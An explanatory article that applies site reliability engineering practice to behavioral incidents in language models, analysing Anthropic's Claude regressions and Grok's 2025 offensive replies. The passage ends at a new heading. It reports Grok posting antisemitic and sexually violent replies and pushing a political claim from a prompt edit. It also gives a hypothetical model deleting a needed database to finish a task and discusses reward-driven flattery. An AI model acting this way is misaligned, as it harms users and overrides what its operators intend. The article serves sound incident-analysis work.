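# Applying site reliability engineering to behavioral incidents in language models

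## Reliability practices and the ways a model's behavior can go wrong

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of running large software services with measured targets, controlled releases, organized responses to failures and written accounts of what went wrong. It began at Google in the early 2000s. Ben Treynor Sloss, who created the group there, told Niall Murphy in *In Conversation* that SRE is what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations department. The standard text is Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten for a second edition.

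Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have adopted much of the vocabulary of site reliability engineering. They run large online services, which have outages like any others. But a language model can also fail while every server is healthy. It can flatter the user, misreport the work it has done, or damage a system it has access to. Companies now write postmortems for these incidents too, and use terms such as "rollback" and "root cause" to discuss them. How well these terms fit depends on what caused the behavior, which is often much harder to establish for a language model than for a web server.

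### Targets, budgets and repairs

An SRE team starts with a service level, which is a measured quality of a service, such as the share of requests it answers correctly. The target for that measure is called a service level objective (SLO). Many firms count hours of uptime, but Google's services run in so many places that some part of them is nearly always up. Google therefore usually measures the share of requests that succeed, according to its *Embracing Risk*. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can return 250 errors and still meet a daily target of 99.99%.

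What the target leaves over is the error budget:

error budget = 1 − SLO

With an SLO of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%, so a service that gives one million responses in the period may get 1,000 of them wrong. Treynor Sloss argues for tolerating some errors because users cannot tell 100% reliability from 99.999%, since their phones and networks fail far more often than that. The budget is therefore meant to be used, and its best use is launching new features, each of which might break something. While budget remains, developers can release what they like. Once they have used it up, the SRE team freezes all launches except urgent fixes until the service is reliable enough again.

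This rule settles a long-standing disagreement between developers, who want to release changes, and operators, who would rather avoid them. They don't have to argue about whether a particular release is too risky, because the count determines whether it can go ahead. The target is a business decision. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it set a lower target for YouTube than for its office software because YouTube was growing fast and needed new features more.

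The arithmetic treats errors as roughly equal, but Google's engineers knew that some are much worse than others. Their example is an address-book application. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, the team fixes the problem soon. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, the team may be right to take the whole service down while it investigates, however much that lowers the availability figure.

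Releases get so much attention because they trigger many outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% of outage triggers to new versions of programs and another 31% to configuration changes. To limit the damage, engineers release gradually. They send a small part of the traffic to the new version, the "canary", and compare it with the rest. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but the overall error rate is only 1% because it receives 5% of the traffic. If the canary does worse than the old version, the engineers perform a rollback, a return to the earlier version. They also keep releases small, because rolling back a release of fifty changes to remove one faulty change also removes the other forty-nine.

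Google records the trigger of an outage separately from its root cause, and the distinction affects what a rollback can do. The trigger is the change or situation that exposes a fault. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a regional outage in March 2020 that occurred when a shift in traffic patterns set off an undiscovered bug in a networking device. Engineers had no release to revert, because none had triggered the outage.

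Reliability depends on how quickly a service is repaired as well as how often it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from the start of an incident, or from its detection, to its repair. A service that fails once every 30 days and takes 43 minutes to fix is available about 99.9% of the time, and halving the repair time improves that figure as much as halving the number of failures. Treynor Sloss counts an incident as repaired only when somebody has correctly assessed the situation and taken the right action, not when they open the alert. Automated repairs can take milliseconds, while humans seldom respond in under two minutes.

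In a major outage, engineers' first job is mitigation, which reduces the harm without necessarily removing the cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* compares them to pilots, who must fly the airplane before working out what is wrong with it. They may divert traffic or switch off a subsystem, save the logs, and look for the cause later.

The next step is the postmortem, a written account of the incident, its impact, its causes, the response and the changes that should prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says it should be blameless. The writer looks for faults in the system and assumes that everybody involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, because people who expect punishment hide things. At a company meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he immediately rolled it back.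 He received applause and two bonuses from his peers.

### Google's quota outage of 2021

Tim Falzone and Treynor Sloss give a good example of a postmortem problem in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX. Google assigns many of its internal services a quota, a limit on the computing resources each may use. An automatic tool called the "rightsizer" compares each service's quota with its actual use and lowers the quota when the service consistently uses less.

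In 2021 the rightsizer received false figures that greatly understated a critical service's usage. The tool worked as designed and calculated a much smaller quota. Google had foreseen that a cut might be wrong, so the tool delayed each cut for several weeks to give someone time to intervene. But it didn't notify anyone of the pending cut, and when the cut took effect, the service failed for lack of resources.

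Google's public report on its outage of December 14, 2020, describes a similar failure in more detail. It may be the same event that Falzone and Treynor Sloss discuss, but they do not connect the two, and the years differ. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* recounts that the login system failed for 47 minutes and took down Gmail, YouTube and much else. In October, engineers had registered the service that identifies users with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place, and these reported the service's use as zero. A grace period delayed the effect, but when it ran out, the quota fell. The rest followed from ordinary design decisions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), the account database could no longer write, so its data went out of date, and the service rejects requests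 on outdated data for security reasons. Google had safety checks against mistaken quota cuts, but they did not cover the case of a single service with a reported load of zero.

An engineer filling in the "root cause" line on a form could name the drop in the quota, the incomplete migration in October, the safety checks that ignored a reading of zero, or Google's original decision to let a program cut quotas unsupervised. Each of these can be explained by an earlier decision. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call this an infinite regress and conclude that the choice of a first event is subjective. In practice, investigators probably stop at the first cause they know how to fix.

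The choice of root cause determines the remedy. If the root cause is the leftover code, the remedy is to delete it, but the next source of false figures will do the same damage. If the root cause is that cuts went ahead unannounced, the remedy is to warn the owners of each service, which would help against false figures from any source. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, the lecturer calls the urge to settle on one cause "root cause seduction" and complains that it gives an illusion of control while the same accident keeps happening.

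Google has responded by adopting a different theory of accidents, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control rather than as a chain of events with an initial cause. Leveson took from cybernetics four conditions that any controller must meet. It needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system and a way to observe the system's state. The rightsizer had a goal and could act, but its observations were false. Falzone and Treynor Sloss admit that Google's engineers had put great care into the quota calculation but understood much less well how usage figures reached it.

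STAMP also defines a hazard state, a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances turn bad enough. Google's system entered one when the tool scheduled the cut, weeks before any user noticed, and anyone who had looked could have ended it. An MTTR that starts at the first failed login leaves out those weeks.

Google applies the theory through two procedures, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search for hazards in advance and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) to investigate incidents afterwards. A CAST investigator diagrams the people and programs that were supposed to keep the system safe, then asks what control each one failed to provide and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

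In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Google reliability engineer Ruben Barroso (2025) applies both ordinary root cause analysis and CAST to one incident, in which a US Census dataset gave Google Maps correct city names in 44 states and wrong ones in six. The root cause analysis found inadequate evaluation tools and a poor choice of which states to sample. Using CAST, Barroso found that the program managers believed the data had been produced the same way in every state, had never imported city names from this source before, and did not know that the default checks failed to match this type of data. Barroso also found several reasons the repair went badly. The engineers thought a rollback might take long and expected the program managers to make quick manual fixes, responsibilities had become unclear as teams changed, and the manual fixes and the rollback then interfered with each other.

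Barroso rates the lessons from CAST far above those from the ordinary method, but this is a practitioner's judgment on one incident, and the second analysis presumably had the findings of the first to build on. Google's evidence for STPA is broader but also comes from the method's advocates. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of hazardous scenarios, found with some engineer-weeks of work per system, but give no count of outages avoided. They also argue that some losses, including privacy breaches, should have an error budget of zero. Regardless of this evidence, several things had to go wrong together to cause the quota outage, and a list of inadequate controls describes that better than a single line in a form.

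### The layers that produce a model's behavior

A language model can go wrong in more places than a quota system can, and these places are of different kinds. Part of the model's behavior comes from training and part from the ordinary software around the trained model.

Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. It usually has three stages:

- **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and each error in prediction shifts the weights slightly. The result has broad knowledge and can continue text in the manner of almost any writer, including many whom no company would want as an assistant.
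- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer continues in the same way on a much smaller set of example conversations, which show how an assistant should reply.
- **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become likelier.

The scores in RL seldom have a single source. One reward signal may come from a program that checks whether computer code passes its tests, another from a separate model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, a third from users' own ratings. In the simplest arrangement the developer adds them up:

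R = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + cₙrₙ

Here each r is the score from one signal, and each c is a coefficient that sets how much that signal counts. The training program uses only the total. If a new signal gives slightly higher scores to agreeable answers, it can outweigh an older signal that had limited agreeableness, in conversations its designers never considered. Each signal may still look sensible when an engineer examines it alone.

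The company can change the software around the weights at any time. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Product code determines which tools the model can use, how much of the earlier conversation it receives and how long it may work on an answer. The serving layer, made up of chips and the programs that run the model on them, generates the text. Filters check inputs or outputs and block some of them.

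| Layer | What the company can inspect | What it takes to revert a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The text collection and the training program, but seldom the effect of any one document | Training again from an earlier checkpoint, or a return to an older model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Every example conversation | Training again from a checkpoint that predates the examples |
| RL | Each signal, its coefficient and the scores it gave | New coefficients affect only further training; the existing weights keep what they learned |
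| System prompt | The full text of every version | Putting the old text back |
| Product code | Every changed line | Redeploying the old version |
| Serving hardware and software | Settings, logs and test outputs | Redeploying, or moving traffic to other machines |
| Filters | Rules and thresholds; a filter that is itself a model also has weights | Restoring the old rules or the old filter |

SRE practices fit the last four rows best. Changes there are discrete, so an engineer can compare yesterday's version with today's and revert one change without affecting the others. The company can inspect training inputs just as well and leave one out of the next training run, but it cannot remove that input from a model that has already learned from it.

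A company can read every weight in its model and compare two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different points in training) number by number. But the comparison yields a vast list of small differences and doesn't show which of them make the model more flattering. The company can therefore roll back the weights only by restoring an entire earlier checkpoint, which loses whatever the later one did better. This is an extreme form of the problem with rolling back a release that bundles fifty changes.

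The two groups of layers also affect each other. Training can leave a disposition in the weights, a tendency to behave a certain way under certain conditions, and those conditions may not arise for months. They may then appear when someone edits the system prompt, the company gives the model a new tool, or users bring it a different sort of task. Google advises troubleshooters to ask what last touched the system, since a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. Engineers who ask this about a model can find the trigger quickly but may miss the disposition. Reverting the prompt stops the behavior but leaves the disposition in place for the next trigger, much as the bug in the networking device would have survived a return to the old traffic.

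### Behavioral incidents and value-related failures

A behavioral incident occurs when a working model does something its developer did not intend and considers harmful or unacceptable. An outage does not qualify, because the model is not working. From the outside, a fault in the serving layer can look like a behavioral incident, because it may make a sound model seem careless or confused.

Under this definition, the developer decides what counts as an incident. That suits the study of incident response, since a company responds only to what it regards as an incident. The drawback is that if a company wanted its model to flatter people, the flattery would not count as an incident, even if it harmed them.

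A value-related failure is a behavioral incident that reflects what the model tends to favor or disregard, rather than a lack of ability or a broken service. Suppose a model working as a programmer's assistant deletes a database that a company still needs. It may have misread a file path, or it may have had clear evidence that the database was in use and deleted it anyway because that was the shortest way to finish the task. The damage is the same in both cases, and the final command in the log may be too. Only the second case is value-related, and better reading skills would not have prevented it. "Favor" and "disregard" here describe a pattern in what the model does across many situations, and using them doesn't require a theory of what else, if anything, goes on inside it.

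The usual alarms miss incidents of this sort. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* counts a response that reports success but carries the wrong content as an error, and notes that only end-to-end tests will catch it. But those tests depend on somebody knowing what the right content is, as somebody does for a web page. A flattering answer arrives on time, with a success code, and the user may well rate it highly. A canary release won't reveal the flattery unless the company has thought to measure it beforehand.

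Google's rule for blameless postmortems is to assume that everyone involved had good intentions. The rule is still useful for the engineers who trained the model, but the writer can't extend it to the model when investigating a value-related failure, because the investigation has to find out whether the model's intentions were good.

### Three tests of a root cause

If the choice of a root cause is partly arbitrary, a company's announcement that it has found one is worth checking. Google defines a root cause modestly, as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and one incident can have several. Three stricter tests can help check such a claim.

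The **removal test** checks whether taking the cause away stops the behavior. It turns Google's definition into an experiment, but it is also the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason. A filter that blocks flattering answers stops users from seeing them, but the lack of a filter didn't cause the flattery. A rollback to last month's model removes the suspected cause along with everything else that changed that month, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

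Removal is harder to confirm in a language model than in a database, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a behavior appeared in one conversation out of 1,000 before a repair, 100 clean conversations afterward are weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unrepaired model would pass that check about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). To be 95% confident that the rate has fallen, the company needs roughly 3,000 clean conversations of the kind in which the behavior used to occur.

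**Restoring the cause brings the behavior back.** In *Effective Troubleshooting*, Google says that engineers can prove a factor caused a problem by reproducing the problem at will, but that they often have to settle for probable causes. Some failures occur only when the system is in a particular state. Others have several joint causes, none sufficient alone, so an engineer who has fixed three things and restores only one may not see the failure return. This test takes minutes for a system prompt, but for a reward signal it requires training a model again with the signal included. Engineers may use a smaller model or a shorter run, and the result may not carry over to the original model.

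**A proposed cause should explain why other models were unaffected.** Google's engineers used this reasoning when a customer's application suddenly became nearly ten times slower. A fault in the shared platform should have slowed other applications too, but they had not slowed down, which was evidence against a platform fault. AI companies usually have several models trained on similar text with similar methods. If all of them were trained on a certain dataset and only one misbehaves, the dataset cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is fair only if the other models have faced the same situations, because a model that has never encountered the trigger may have the same disposition without anyone noticing.

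In the login outage of December 2020, the false reading of zero does well as a candidate cause on all the tests. Without it the quota would not have fallen, and engineers could presumably repeat the failure in a test system by feeding in the same reading. The error also concerned the one service caught between two quota systems, which explains why the cut fell there. In the 2021 account, the missing notice of the pending cut passes the removal test, because a notice might well have prevented the outage. But if the tool sent no notices to anyone, the lack of one cannot explain why this service failed and neighboring services did not.

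The company should still fix the missing notice. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on investigating technical failures, distinguishes the causal factors that characterize an individual incident from the root causes that threaten future safety. By that definition, the missing notice is more plausibly the root cause, because it left every service on the quota system exposed to the next false reading. A company can use the three tests to find what produced a given incident and still neglect the separate question of which repair would protect the most.

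## Claude's quality regressions of 2025 and 2026: causes outside the weights

Anthropic published postmortems in September 2025 and April 2026 after weeks of complaints that Claude had gotten worse. Both times, its engineers found the causes in the software around the model, and the weights had not changed. SRE methods should work best in such cases. The repairs did go much as they would for a web service, but Anthropic took weeks to establish that anything was wrong.

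### Three serving bugs in August 2025

Claude runs on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and Anthropic aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three separate bugs reached users between August 5 and August 26.

On August 5, the first bug began sending some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, where they got worse answers. Anthropic was preparing those servers for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

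About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server in this period. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. The bug affected less than 0.0004% of requests made to Claude through Google's cloud service.

The second bug was a faulty configuration that engineers deployed to the TPU servers on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this bug or the next one affected.

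The third bug, which had a longer history, affected how the serving software chooses each token. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks at random among the most likely. Ranking the candidates exactly was slow because the model runs across dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. Its errors should have affected only very unlikely candidates, but under some conditions it dropped the most likely one. If the model gives "Paris" a 97% chance of coming next and the software drops it, the user gets something from the other 3%.

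In December 2024, engineers noticed likely tokens disappearing and installed a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between two number formats, which made different steps of the calculation rank different tokens highest. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the approximate method used to find the highest-ranked tokens also had a fault, which the workaround had been hiding. While the workaround was in place, the lack of missing tokens was weak evidence that they had found the whole cause.

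This bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran just before it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. They confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

Rollback worked only on the models that engineers knew were affected. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of its serving software, which it had already reverted for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. Similarly, Anthropic listed the token-selection bug as resolved on September 9 on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), then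 found three days later that the bug also affected Opus 3.

### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

All of this was silent degradation, a fall in quality that raises no error. Even the misrouted requests got complete answers on time.

Anthropic ran evaluations (sets of test tasks used to score a model), had engineers spot-check the answers, and released new versions to a small canary group first. According to Anthropic, these checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent that writes a broken line may see the error message, fix the line, and still pass the test, only more slowly.

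The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. A discussion of a smaller fault in January 2026 shows how noisy they can be. It concerned an outside tracker that ran Claude Code once a day on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied that a fault had entered the product on January 26 and that the team had rolled it back on January 28. But one of SWE-bench's creators warned in the same thread that much of the movement in the tracker's scores could be chance, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. With a pass rate near 50%, the typical chance error on 50 tasks can be as large as seven percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07), which is enough to hide a real drop of three points.

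Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it also kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Google's advice to ask what last touched a system would have led engineers to the change, but only once they were confident there was a problem and knew when it had worsened.

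Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that users reach. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who found it more striking that the company seemed to have no unit tests, which check a small piece of a program against a known answer. His criticism applies especially well to the token-selection bug, because a test can check whether a list of the most likely tokens includes the most likely one without anyone judging the quality of the writing. A unit test might still have missed a bug that appeared only with certain settings, but it would have tested the part of the program that failed. Anthropic did add a direct check of this kind for the second bug, a test for unexpected characters in the output.

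### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next round of complaints concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026) attributed them to three changes in the product. Users who accessed the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Exposure | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
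| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting length | April 16 to April 20 | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

**Reasoning effort.** Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an effort setting influences how much it writes. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. Anthropic knew from its own tests that medium gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It announced the change in the product, where users could switch back. Most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

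**Discarded reasoning.** Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made an edit. It also caches processed parts of the conversation so that the next request doesn't have to process them again, but the cache empties after a period without activity. Resuming a long session then means reprocessing the whole conversation. To reduce this processing, engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.

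A bug made the program delete Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. How rare such sessions are depends on how people work. Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's post in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on one computer and estimated that they took up more prompting time than new sessions.

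Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards they asked Claude to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the code was faulty when it ran the test, and it gave no figure for false alarms.

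**Length limits.** Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. Anthropic had noticed that the extra length made it better at hard problems but also used more tokens. For the model's release on April 16, engineers added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

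The three changes reached different users on different dates, and together they looked like one vague decline. They also made repairs harder to confirm. Someone who often returned to old sessions would have seen little improvement when the default effort went back up on April 7, because the reasoning bug remained for three more days. The length limits took effect six days after Anthropic fixed that bug. A user could reasonably have concluded that none of the repairs had worked.

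### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the effect of the length limits by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt and scoring the results on a broader set of evaluations than it had used before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the length-limit instruction in the April 20 release.

This diagnostic method is simple, but the scoring can be expensive. If the 3% drop was, say, from 50% of tasks passed to 47%, it can take about 2,100 attempts with each version of the prompt to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 95% level. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by luck. The 3% drop appeared in two models, which makes it less likely to be luck, but Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size.

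Lines can also interact. Anthropic said that the length limits hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line at a time can reveal such a combination, because removing either part breaks it up. But it can miss two lines that each cause the same harm, such as two separate requests for brevity, because the harm continues when only one is removed. Engineers would have to remove both together to notice, and a prompt of 40 lines has 780 pairs to test.

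InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced reversal, and who wrote a script to counteract them. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which is not the wording Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true. InfoQ took the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed five problems at once, so its success doesn't show that the length limits were to blame.

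### How the causes fare on the three tests

The routing bug passes all three tests of a root cause. Correcting the routing removed the fault. The traffic change of August 29 accidentally served as the restoration test, since it increased the number of misrouted requests and complaints rose with it. The bug also explains which users had trouble, because requests through Google's cloud service were almost never misrouted.

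Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the token-selection bug on a TPU and gave correct results on an ordinary processor. This is strong evidence about the TPU's software but weaker evidence about Sonnet 4. The engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model, and their precautionary rollback could have removed some other fault without anyone knowing.

The effort setting is the easiest cause to test, since any user can switch it to medium and back. The reasoning bug is also a good explanation, because it accounts for both the forgetfulness and the fast-draining usage limits, and it should not have affected people who never left a session idle. For the length limits, the ablation compares Claude Code with and without the line, so it tests both removing and restoring it, but the effect is small.

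These results support each cause separately. They don't establish that the three changes explain everything users complained about.

### The complaints and Anthropic's reply

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, who analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude was reasoning less and had become more likely to edit code before studying it. She also found that the depth of reasoning had already fallen about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem.

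In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that part of the apparent drop in reasoning was an illusion. Claude Code had stopped displaying reasoning by default, so the saved transcripts no longer contained it, although the model still produced it. Cherny also named two real changes. Since February 9, a feature called adaptive thinking had let Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason, and in March Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Cherny defended the medium default as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic reversed it within days.

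Some hours later, after reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that these sessions had run at high effort, so the default effort setting could not explain their problems. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. The user tried this and still got poor results.

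The April postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. The reasoning bug was active at the time, but it deleted reasoning that Claude had already produced, so it is a poor explanation for turns in which Claude produced none. If Anthropic investigated adaptive thinking and ruled it out, the postmortem should have included that result. Users also objected that Anthropic had closed Laurenzo's report while Cherny was still discussing a possible fault on the forum.

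*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, describes customers who felt "gaslit". Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then defended some of the changes as benefiting them, and acknowledged the missteps only in late April. Some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by then. Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency and told Fortune that the problems had specific technical causes, which it said it had documented in full.

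The company's slowness is easier to understand given that reports of degraded models often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison had remarked in 2025. Anthropic says that the early reports in March were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Outside measurements did little to settle the matter. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, but the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1, which is little evidence of a decline.

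Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had degraded Claude to save some. The company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has repeatedly denied degrading its models on purpose. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, which is consistent with the denial, since nobody at Anthropic had expected the damage that two of them did. This suggests checking such changes for silent degradation, because the savings are easy to measure, whereas the loss of quality may be too small or too rare for existing tests to detect.

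### New checks on prompts and releases

After the April incident, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt. For any change that might trade away intelligence, it said it would add a waiting period and then release the change gradually.

By July the system prompt also had a designated owner who must approve every edit, Shihipar said in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Cat Wu said in the same interview that when a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a test set for its automated reviewer.

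Wu said the team could not be completely confident that an edit to the prompt improved the product. The team mainly tests whether Claude makes the right decisions and fixes the bug, and is adding tests for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. It chooses these tests from user feedback, so someone has to notice a habit before the team can test for it. That is harder when Claude Code runs unattended. One user quoted by InfoQ said that a person working with Claude can see a drop in quality and correct course, but in an automated pipeline the drop may not show until three tasks later.

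## Grok's offensive posts of 2025: a prompt change acting on a trained model

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when anyone tags @grok under a post. In May and July 2025, it posted replies that xAI itself condemned. Both times the company blamed text in the system prompt, as Anthropic later did for one of Claude Code's regressions. In May, somebody had instructed Grok to raise the subject that caused the scandal. The instructions that xAI blamed in July did not mention Jews or Hitler, so the content of those posts must have come from somewhere else.

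### The South Africa replies of May 2025

On May 14, Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that Musk has repeated and the South African government denies. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points (Newsday, 2025).

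xAI's explanation was similar. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, the company said that an unauthorized change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the employee, publish the instruction or explain how the change had got past review.

Something similar had happened in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the edit as soon as people pointed it out. According to Fortune (2025), he took this as a sign that the system was "working as it should".

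After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The May incident is weak evidence about Grok's values, because developers train models to follow the system prompt and this prompt apparently contained the offending topic. Restoring the old text removed every cause except the weak review process that had let the edit through.

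### Sixteen hours in July

Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The company also edited the public prompt, which, according to PolitiFact, now instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

Late on Monday, July 7, xAI updated code that prepares the input for @grok and accidentally added an old set of instructions to the prompt. Users in Poland, where it was already Tuesday morning, soon got Grok to swear about a politician, according to *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours video that reconstructs the day. At about 8 AM in California, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of white children. Grok replied that people with such surnames were often behind "extreme leftist hate". Screenshots spread, and users competed to provoke worse replies. Grok recommended Hitler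 as the man to deal with the problem, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote sexually violent posts about a real commentator.

| Event (Pacific time) | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change | May 14, about 3:15 AM | July 7, about 11 PM |
| Detection by xAI | Not disclosed | Morning of July 8 |
| End of the replies | Within hours, exact time not disclosed | July 8, about 3:13 PM, when xAI disabled @grok |
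| Public explanation | Late on May 15 | Late on July 11 |

xAI switched Grok's text replies off before it knew the cause, which is the order that reliability engineers recommend. But the switch came seven hours after the Steinberg exchange, and the monitoring team promised in May had either missed the first night's posts or failed to act on them.

The other two promises did not help either. The stray instructions entered through code, so they did not appear in the published prompt, and a rule about reviewing prompt edits might not cover a code change that alters the prompt indirectly. Publishing the prompt even led outsiders to examine the wrong text. On July 9, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was still discussing, in *No, Grok, No*, whether the public "politically incorrect" line could have caused the posts. xAI needed to check the complete prompt that the model receives, including everything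 the software adds.

xAI said that it then deleted the stray instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system, and tested it on simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. It added monitoring and pre-release checks, and again promised to publish the prompt. Openness did not extend to every product. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, passed on a report that the most expensive version of Grok had measures to stop it from disclosing its instructions.

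### xAI's argument that the model was not at fault

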